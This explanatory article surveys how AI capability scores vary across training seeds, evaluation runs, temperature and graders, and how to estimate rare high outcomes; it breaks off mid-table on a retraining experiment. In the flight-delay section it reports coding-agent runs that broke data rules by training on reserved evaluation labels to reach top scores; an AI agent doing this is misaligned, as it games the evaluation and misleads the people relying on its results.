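# Measuring tail risks of capability outcomes across repeated AI training and evaluation runs

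## What changes between runs and what counts as a tail

Developers build an AI model by following a recipe: an architecture, training data, a training method and its settings. Two models built from the same recipe will score differently because training involves random choices, and a single model's scores can also differ from one test to the next. Evaluators usually average the scores, which is sensible for measuring how a system typically performs. But they can learn little from an average about the rare outcomes far above it, such as a training run that yields an unusually able model, or the one attempt that succeeds where the others fail. Measuring the tail risk of capability means estimating how often such outcomes occur and how high they reach.

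The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. An evaluator who had seen only one of those ten attempts would have had a 70% chance of reporting that no model could finish.

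### Where the variation comes from

Randomness enters before training starts, when software sets the network's initial weights to random numbers. A number called the seed determines those weights, and a seed also determines the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varied both across ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between models with different seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, and only those two had sudden spikes in training loss.

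In post-training, the next stage, developers tune the model on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Because those answers are sampled randomly, chance affects the resulting weights. Post-training also changes abilities unevenly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The success rate rose on 69 of 104 banking tasks and fell on 28, and 46 of the changes were larger than sampling noise would readily explain. With only one tuned model, we can't tell how much of this pattern a second tuning run would repeat.

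Then someone has to choose a checkpoint, a saved state of the model from its training. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts when AISI tested it, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the increase. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

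The remaining sources of variation arise after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws a token other than the most likely one. Tools, servers and simulated users in the test environment add more variation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business benchmark that Milletarì and Kundu used, counts connection errors and other system faults as failed attempts, so some of the measured spread comes from those faults.

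The grader is the last source of variation. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that another benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems dropped two problems in July 2026 because the checking programs could not reliably detect correct solutions. Such grading errors barely change an average but matter much more in the tail. If a grader wrongly passes one failure in a hundred, it will record about as many false successes as real ones on a task that the model solves one time in a hundred.

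### Why temperature 0 does not make results identical

Even at temperature 0, the same question often produces different answers when it is repeated, although the software always takes the token with the highest score and makes no random draw.

The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the batch size. So the number of other people using the service can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher, and every later token depends on which one that is.

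Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes these differences to server load, which changes the batch size and therefore the order of additions, rather than to the common explanation that processor cores finish in a random order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU), gave identical bits each time. The company also sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test such routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

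In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one answer changed at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128, so larger batches do not always produce larger differences.

Differences in wording between runs sometimes change the score. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations, or roughly three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) describe two runs of a model at temperature 0 on the same software repair task. The outputs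 matched for the first 93 tokens, then one run set out to find a particular class in the code, while the other set out to look over the source more generally. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

Making runs repeatable does not solve the problem, because perfectly deterministic software would return the same answer every time, and that answer would still be a single draw from what the model can produce. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what is being measured. One of the coding models that Bjarnason and colleagues studied solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

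### Two levels of variation

Trained models differ because of their starting weights, data order, post-training and the choice of checkpoint. Results from a single model also vary because of sampling, the environment and the grader. A simple statistical description therefore has two levels: a recipe produces trained models, and each trained model produces evaluation results.

Suppose that the $r$-th training run yields a model whose long-run average score is $\mu_r$. These averages vary around the recipe's own mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma_B^2$, the between-run variance. Each evaluation run of that model lands around $\mu_r$ with variance $\sigma_W^2$, the within-run variance. If an evaluator has $R$ training runs, tests each one $m$ times and averages everything, the variance of the overall mean is

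$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Rm}.$$

The second term shrinks with every extra test, but the first shrinks only with extra training runs, because all the tests of one model share whatever luck that model had in training. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula with tasks in place of training runs and attempts in place of evaluation runs. With 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each, they show that treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073.

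In a hypothetical example for training runs, the between-run standard deviation is 3 points, the within-run standard deviation is 6 points, and the budget allows 100 tests.

| Training runs | Tests of each | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9/1 + 36/100 = 9.36 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 9/10 + 36/100 = 1.26 | 1.12 |

Someone who tested the single model 100 times would see scores with a standard deviation of 6 points and would normally report a standard error of 6/√100, or 0.6. That figure is right for that one model but five times too small for the recipe, and more tests of the same model would not bring the true error below 3. The evaluator also could not discover that the floor is 3, because one model gives no estimate of the spread between models.

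The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Neither term includes a fault common to every test, such as a grader that always rejects one correct answer, and averaging does not remove such a fault.

For frontier models, the most capable of their time, $R$ is normally 1 because training costs too much to repeat just to estimate a statistic. Studies of repeated runs become scarce well below that scale. The original Pythia suite of language models went up to 12 billion parameters with one training run per size, and van der Wal and colleagues stopped their repeated runs at 410 million for lack of computing power. The main difficulty in this subject is that almost nobody has measured the between-run spread of the models people worry about most.

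### What counts as a tail

Even when the variance between runs is known, the probability of an extreme result also depends on the shape of the distribution. For example, two hypothetical training recipes could both have a between-run standard deviation of 3 points. If the first recipe's scores are normally distributed, about one run in 740 produces a model 9 or more points above the mean. If the second recipe gives the same score in 90% of runs and a score 10 points higher in the rest, the higher score is 9 points above the mean, so one run in ten produces a model that strong.

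Some vocabulary helps here. The reference distribution is the spread of outcomes against which one judges a new result ordinary or extreme, and the verdict depends on which runs go into it. A quantile is a cut-off within that spread: 95% of outcomes lie at or below the 0.95 quantile. The upper tail is the set of rare outcomes at the high-capability end, for instance those above the 0.95 quantile. The exceedance probability turns this around. It starts from a threshold $t$, perhaps a score that would trigger extra safeguards, and gives the chance $P(Y > t)$ that a run scores above it. Both levels have tails, one made up of trained models and one made up of a single model's attempts. (Other measures look at how high the outcomes in the tail are, as well as how many there are.)

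Estimating an exceedance probability requires a count of all attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, complain that this count is missing for AI's published mathematical results, so the announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark of 68 unsolved problems fixes the count at one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The benchmark's public results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists solutions from extra attempts with bigger budgets separately and leaves them out of the scores. That seems right, because successes at $300 and successes at many times that cost belong to different distributions.

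### One success in k, or k out of k

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, pass@1 is the chance $p$ that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, which equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed, which equals $p^k$. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k as a measure of reliability.

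Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so one estimates from $n$ attempts of which $c$ succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction in pass@k counts the groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success, and the fraction in pass^k counts the groups that contain only successes. With AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts and $k=2$, there are 45 possible pairs. Twenty-one contain no success, so pass@2 is $1 - 21/45$, or 53%. Three contain two successes, so pass^2 is $3/45$, or 7%. Substituting the observed rate of 0.3 into $p^k$ would give 9% instead. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut gives too high an estimate on average because raising a noisy estimate to a power inflates it.

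For a whole benchmark, the estimates have to be made for each task and then averaged. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its true pass@5 is about 75%. Putting the 35% average into the formula gives 88%, because the average hides how hard most of the tasks are.

A model that can solve a task may still record zero successes. If it solves the task one time in twenty on average, there is a 36% chance that twenty attempts all fail. The estimate of pass@k is then zero for every $k$, and the usual standard error is also zero, so the estimate wrongly appears certain.

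Both formulas require the attempts to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the practical condition that earlier attempts must leave the environment unchanged for later ones. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts share some hidden condition, the probability that all of them succeed is higher than $p^k$. By the same reasoning, the probability of at least one success is lower than the simple formula implies.

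A trained model is a shared condition of this kind. If a recipe gives a 60% success rate in half its training runs and 0% in the other half, the average success rate is 30%. Two attempts by one randomly chosen model produce at least one success 42% of the time, compared with 51% for one attempt by each of two randomly chosen models from separate runs.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model that can write a working cyberattack might nearly always decline, or try another approach first. Three complete attacks in ten attempts are good evidence of capability, and they also give a rough frequency, but only for that prompt, those tools and that budget.

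Milletarì and Kundu similarly read the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. In their comparison, reinforcement learning clearly raised the Qwen model's pass@1, but the tuned and untuned versions were almost indistinguishable at $k=20$. On that benchmark, training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve some of the time. Milletarì and Kundu add that pass@k describes the current model and is not an upper limit on what further training could achieve.

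A success rate does not cleanly separate poor planning from poor execution. A model that failed seven times in ten may have rarely chosen a workable plan, or it may have chosen well and then made a mistake somewhere in a long sequence of steps.

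## The case for averaging the spread away

A researcher who gets a different score on every run can treat the differences as measurement error and report the mean of repeated runs with an error bar. The strongest version of this view is that the differences mostly have nothing to do with ability. A run that scored unusually high did so through luck on the particular test questions, and would do no better than the other runs on new ones. If that is right, the upper tail contains lucky scores and no unusually able models.

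### Lucky seeds in image classifiers

The best evidence comes from image classifiers small enough to train tens of thousands of times. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2024) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the training data, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Some runs scored above 95%, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. That range is wider than the gap between the benchmark's two leading methods, which was less than a point for most of its history.

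Jordan then split the test images into two halves and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

An invented example shows how scores can vary when ability does not. Suppose every network gets the same 8,942 images right and the same 58 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the remaining 1,000 right. The average score is 94.42%, and the standard deviation is about 16 images, or 0.16 points. These networks are equally good, yet their scores vary about as much as Jordan's did. On a test with a hundred times as many images of the same kind, the standard deviation would be 0.016 points.

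Jordan's general version starts from $\varepsilon_i$, the fraction of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If errors on different images are independent across runs, the variance of the score on $n$ images is $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. When one network really is better than another, it tends to do better on many images at once, which adds variance beyond this amount. Subtracting the independent part therefore gives an estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

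$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{true}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test score}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

For the fully trained networks, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 for test accuracy. The top scores are also consistent with ordinary variation, since a normal distribution with Jordan's mean and standard deviation would put about 3 runs in 60,000 above 95%.

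Jordan found several limits to this argument. Networks that had made only 4 passes through the data differed in true accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, compared with 0.56 in the observed scores. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the formula put the standard deviation of its true accuracy at only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its spread came from differences in true accuracy.

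When the test photographs differed in kind from the training photographs, the variance in true accuracy was at least six times larger. This last exception seems the most important for judging frontier models, because evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities often test models on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### Fifty pre-training runs

PolyPythias, with its fifty runs, is the closest equivalent for language models. Van der Wal and colleagues compared accuracy across seeds on eight sets of questions. On four of them, every model did about as well as guessing, and scores near chance look stable whatever the models can do. The evidence for stable averages therefore comes from the other four, where accuracy rose with model size and varied little between seeds.

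Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, perhaps because the models all began with the same wrong default answers, then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four options and models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on only about 63% of answers, and this can happen even when their accuracy is nearly the same. This fits Jordan's account, in which the number of correct answers is stable but which questions are answered correctly varies.

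Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its size on any of the four informative sets. Only the two runs with loss spikes qualified, and both scored unusually low.

The researchers could also identify the two outlier runs from their weights. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which sorted each checkpoint into one of five states according to measurements such as the size and variance of the weights. The stable runs moved through the states in order, while the outliers fell back to earlier states, departing from this order long before their scores dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, and by then a developer has already paid for most of the run.

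No run was a high outlier, as the averaging view predicts, but fifty runs are too few to rule such outliers out. If 5% of runs were unusually capable, fifty runs would contain none about 8% of the time. The two-standard-deviation rule can also miss outliers when there are only ten runs per size, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to detect it.

In an earlier project, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2 models from different seeds, on 210 billion tokens each. The models have 7 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the largest in PolyPythias. According to van der Wal and colleagues, the checkpoints are not public, so other researchers cannot search them for outliers. Even if they could, there is a 60% chance that ten runs would include no outlier of a kind that occurs in one run in twenty.

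Recent fine-tuning results seem to vary more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than the effect of any change they tried in the data or training recipe. The lowest-scoring run left out the final-answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so some of the gap may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

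In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents trained a 4-billion-parameter model, and most standard deviations across three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points. The largest was 6.9 points, on coding questions. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to about six times it. A supporter of averaging could fairly call this a reason to do more runs.

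### The same coding agent ten times

Evaluators more often keep one trained model and test it repeatedly. Bjarnason and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check each fix. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. Ten runs of each of the twelve combinations gave 60,000 attempts.

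Within a single combination, the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At temperature 0, the standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and stayed the same in the other two. Temperature 0 did change how soon the runs diverged. For one model on one scaffold, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56.

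These results look like ordinary noise. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, which is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues observed. They also tested each set of ten scores for normality, and one of the twelve sets failed. With twelve tests at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. But such a test has little power with only ten runs, as the researchers acknowledge, and ten runs provide almost no information about events rarer than one in ten.

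### How many runs a comparison needs

If the scores of repeated runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two agents with $n$ runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With one run each and $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so an agent that is truly 2 points better would lose the comparison about 17% of the time.

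A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a true difference $\Delta$ reliably:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With $\sigma = 1.5$, detecting a 2-point gain requires 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain requires 36. On SWE-bench Verified, detecting the 1-point gain would take 36,000 attempts.

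This calculation applies only to two trained models on a fixed set of tasks. Generalizing the comparison to other tasks of the same kind adds uncertainty, because the result depends on which tasks were chosen. A paired comparison reduces that uncertainty by subtracting one model's success rate from the other's on each task before averaging.

Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on 98 simulated retail tasks. The original model's success rate was 64.0% (standard error 4.1 points), and the tuned model's was 67.9% (standard error 4.2). If the two results were independent, the 3.9-point gain would have a standard error of 5.9 and mean very little. The paired standard error was only 0.8, because the same tasks tended to be hard for both models, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task cancels that shared difficulty. Pairing does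 not cancel the luck in each model's own attempts, so the figures of 9 and 36 runs above still apply.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for comparing two agents when each has been run only once. The test counts only the tasks that exactly one agent solved. Suppose agent A alone solves 30 of 500 tasks and agent B alone solves 20, so A leads by 2 percentage points. The test statistic is $(|30-20|-1)^2/50$, or about 1.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

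Small tests are noisier still. On the 30 questions of AIME'24, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has an even chance of answering each of ten questions correctly and always gets the same result on the other 20, its score has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports variation of up to 15% across 20 evaluation seeds on this test, and up to 13% on a 40-question test. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that on AIME 2025, which also has 30 questions, results can differ considerably between two separate sets of five runs.

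### When the differences between runs are real

A very large test removes the luck Jordan described, but identical coding-agent runs can still differ. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents never saw. The score was AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.

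Six pairings of an agent with a model were each run 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, the median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, while the best and worst pairing averages differed by only 0.0095. Random error from the choice of test flights was about 0.0005, so the agents' programs did differ in quality. Some of that quality was specific to the year, though. On flights from the following year, the spread between runs halved, and the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

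Averaging is still the right way to compare agents, but it takes more runs than most evaluators do. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimated that distinguishing the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, yet the smaller model would still score higher in 28% of comparisons based on a single run of each.

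### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent answers

An average of 50% could mean that a model always solves half the tasks, or that it solves every task half the time. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside accuracy to distinguish such cases:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

In this formula, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between attempts at the same task. An ICC of 1 means the model gets the same result every time it repeats a task. An ICC near 0 means its chance of success depends little on the task.

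The researchers tested models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark with three difficulty levels whose questions require reasoning and tools. Both models in the table could search the web. The last column follows from the published ICC and between-question variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Variance between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 |
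| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 |

The last column shows that GPT-5's results at Level 3 varied about twice as much as GPT-4o's between attempts at the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues read GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it was more consistent, but its ICC was higher only because its variance between questions was larger by an even greater factor. GPT-4o had little room to vary because it nearly always failed. The ICC is useful for describing how a benchmark behaves with a particular model, but it is a poor measure of how much that model's results vary between attempts.

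One of the paper's formulas for the standard error also wrongly assumes that every attempt is independent. For GPT-5 at Level 3, it would give a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The published interval, which accounts for the small number of questions (26), is about 16 points either way.

### A stable mean with rare extreme runs

Averaging shows which system usually does better, but a small error bar can be accurate for the mean without ruling out extreme results. Suppose that one run in a hundred scores 20 points above the rest. Those runs raise the long-run mean by only 0.2 points, and a set of ten runs has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

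In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Five trained on labelled data reserved for evaluation, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were scoring. These ten runs produced the seven highest scores. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but narrowed the gap between the best and worst pairing averages only from 0.0098 to 0.0095. The top score was about eight ordinary standard deviations above a typical average, so a normal curve fitted to the compliant runs would have given it a probability of almost zero.

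These runs were not better at the permitted task, and five of them had more labelled data than the rules allowed. But none had access to the test flights, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka think the extra data may have produced a real improvement. The runs took a different approach from the others, so they may belong to a separate cluster.

The average score on a mathematics test can also stay steady while the number of questions solved at least once changes. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on AIME 2026, with eight attempts at each of 30 questions under three evaluation seeds. The average scores were 35.0%, 35.8% and 33.3%, and the shares of questions solved at least once were 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7%. The model therefore solved the most questions under the seed with the lowest average. Luck could easily explain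 this, but an error bar around the 35% average would not show how much the share solved at least once might vary.

The best design for estimating a mean can be a bad one for finding rare successes. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, with a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator gets the most precise mean by testing as many tasks as possible and repeating each one less. In their example, 100 tasks with 4 attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each. But if a model solves a particular task one time in fifty, 4 attempts have an 8% chance of producing at least one success, while 40 attempts have a 55% chance.

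Jordan's split test suggests checking an unusually high score by retesting the same trained model on new questions. If the score falls back to the average, the first result was probably luck. Evaluators can do this only if they have kept the individual scores and the trained model, and nobody else can do it if the report gives only a mean and an error bar.

### Whether the spread shrinks as models improve

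Better models might eventually make all of this less important. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, split models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the part of the error that is the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The researchers measured the share of error due to variance in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. In every case, the share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models had a smaller share on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the share stayed the same or rose with size.

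Variance can make up a larger share of error even as the spread shrinks. Suppose an older model has an error of 40, of which 10 is variance, and a newer one has an error of 10, of which 5 is variance. The share has doubled, from 25% to 50%, while the variance has halved. Hägele and colleagues report that total error, bias and variance all fell as models grew, which supports the averaging view on any fixed set of tasks.

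The variance of a pass-or-fail result helps explain why hard tasks behave differently. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds and largest when it succeeds half the time. As models improve, their results should therefore become steadier on tasks they have nearly mastered and more variable on tasks they are just beginning to solve. The GAIA figures fit this pattern. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the variance between attempts fell at the easiest level and rose at the hardest.

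Evaluators of dangerous capabilities care most about those newly solvable tasks, and the tasks are getting longer. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow with length, because an early difference affects every later step, but they did not compare tasks of different lengths. Hägele and colleagues found that giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors only slightly more consistent. Combining several answers reduced variance more directly, though an agent cannot combine several attempts at an action it can't undo. Hägele and colleagues tested models from summer 2025, and their method needs a known correct answer, so the results may not carry over to open-ended work that lasts for days.

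## The case that rare training runs differ in kind

One view is that models either learn certain skills in training or don't, so the scores from many runs form two clusters with few runs in between. An average over all runs describes neither cluster. If only a few models learn a skill, they make up the upper tail. They would score just as high on a fresh set of questions, whereas on the averaging view, an unusually high score comes from an ordinary model that was lucky with the questions.

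### How two clusters can look like a sudden jump

Suppose that a share $q$ of training runs learn a skill and the rest fail. The distribution of scores is then a mixture,

$$f(y) = q\,f_1(y) + (1-q)\,f_0(y),$$

where $f_1$ describes the scores of successful runs and $f_0$ those of failed runs. If the two clusters have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the overall mean is $q\mu_1 + (1-q)\mu_0$ and the overall variance is

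$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2 + q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2.$$

The last term comes from not knowing which cluster a run will land in. If two clusters are 50 points apart, with very little variation inside each, and half the runs succeed, the standard deviation is 25 points. If 2% succeed, it is only 7 points, and the successful runs lie about seven standard deviations above the mean. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would make such runs practically impossible, but they occur once in fifty runs.

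The share $q$ tends to rise as models grow. In this invented example, a failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores 90.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | 45 | 0 or 90 |
| 4 | 80% | 72 | 90 |
| 5 (largest) | 95% | 85.5 | 90 |

The average score rises steadily with size, but a researcher who trains one model of each size would not see this. About 72% of such series would show a single jump from 0 to 90, most often at the third or fourth size. In another 27%, at least one model would score 0 after a smaller one had scored 90. Two researchers using the same recipe could therefore mistake chance for an effect of scale and disagree about the size at which the skill "emerges".

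### Hundreds of runs on counting and addition

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, think that sudden jumps in capability are real for individual models, but that the probability of a jump changes gradually with model size. They disagree with two explanations of emergence proposed before anyone looked at many seeds. Some researchers held that a model becomes able to learn certain skills only at a particular size. Others held that the jumps came from harsh scoring rules, which give no credit until an answer is completely right.

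The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two tasks. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and lists every number from the first to the second. They trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. They made addition easier by marking which digits line up and letting the models write the answer backwards. At each model size, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add, changing only the seed.

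At many sizes, the addition models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that couldn't. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at one size, while the average rose much more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the longer sums right. Both the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, even across the size where the most common score jumped.

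They also compared series of counting models of increasing size, using the same seed number throughout each series. One series (seed 93) stayed low and then rose sharply, while another (seed 205) climbed almost in a straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the models in each series are separate draws.

The distribution itself changed abruptly in one case. The smallest addition models all failed on longer numbers, but some runs succeeded once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text). On the counting task, single-layer networks were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide they were. So $q$ can be exactly zero below some minimum capacity. It may stay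 small over some range above that minimum, and this is where a rare run could differ most from other runs of the same setup.

$q$ does not always rise with size, either. When Zhao and colleagues widened the four-layer counting networks, average accuracy first fell and then recovered, while accuracy among successful runs (those above 50%) kept improving. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded. The extra width had made the skill harder to acquire, but an evaluator who saw a larger model fail where a smaller one had succeeded could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had made the skill harder to perform.

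### Whether the scoring rule creates the clusters

A strict scoring rule can exaggerate small differences. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, will get a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit, the figure is 67%. So two clusters of exact-match scores could in principle come from models whose underlying ability varies quite smoothly.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability and changes continuously. For each test sequence $x$ they took the loss on its worst token, then averaged over the test set $X$:

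$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L_i(x).$$

They used the worst token because most tokens in a failed answer are still correct, and averaging over all of them would hide the failure. The addition runs still formed two clusters. In the counting runs, about a quarter of the two-layer networks failed, and the failures formed a broad bump on a long tail instead of a sharp second peak. The scoring rule therefore doesn't explain the split in the addition runs, but it may make some other splits look sharper than they are.

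### Retraining part of a language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. Then they trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They did this with 80 sets of random weights for each mixture.

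| Share of MMLU questions in the training mixture | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All runs around or above 25% |

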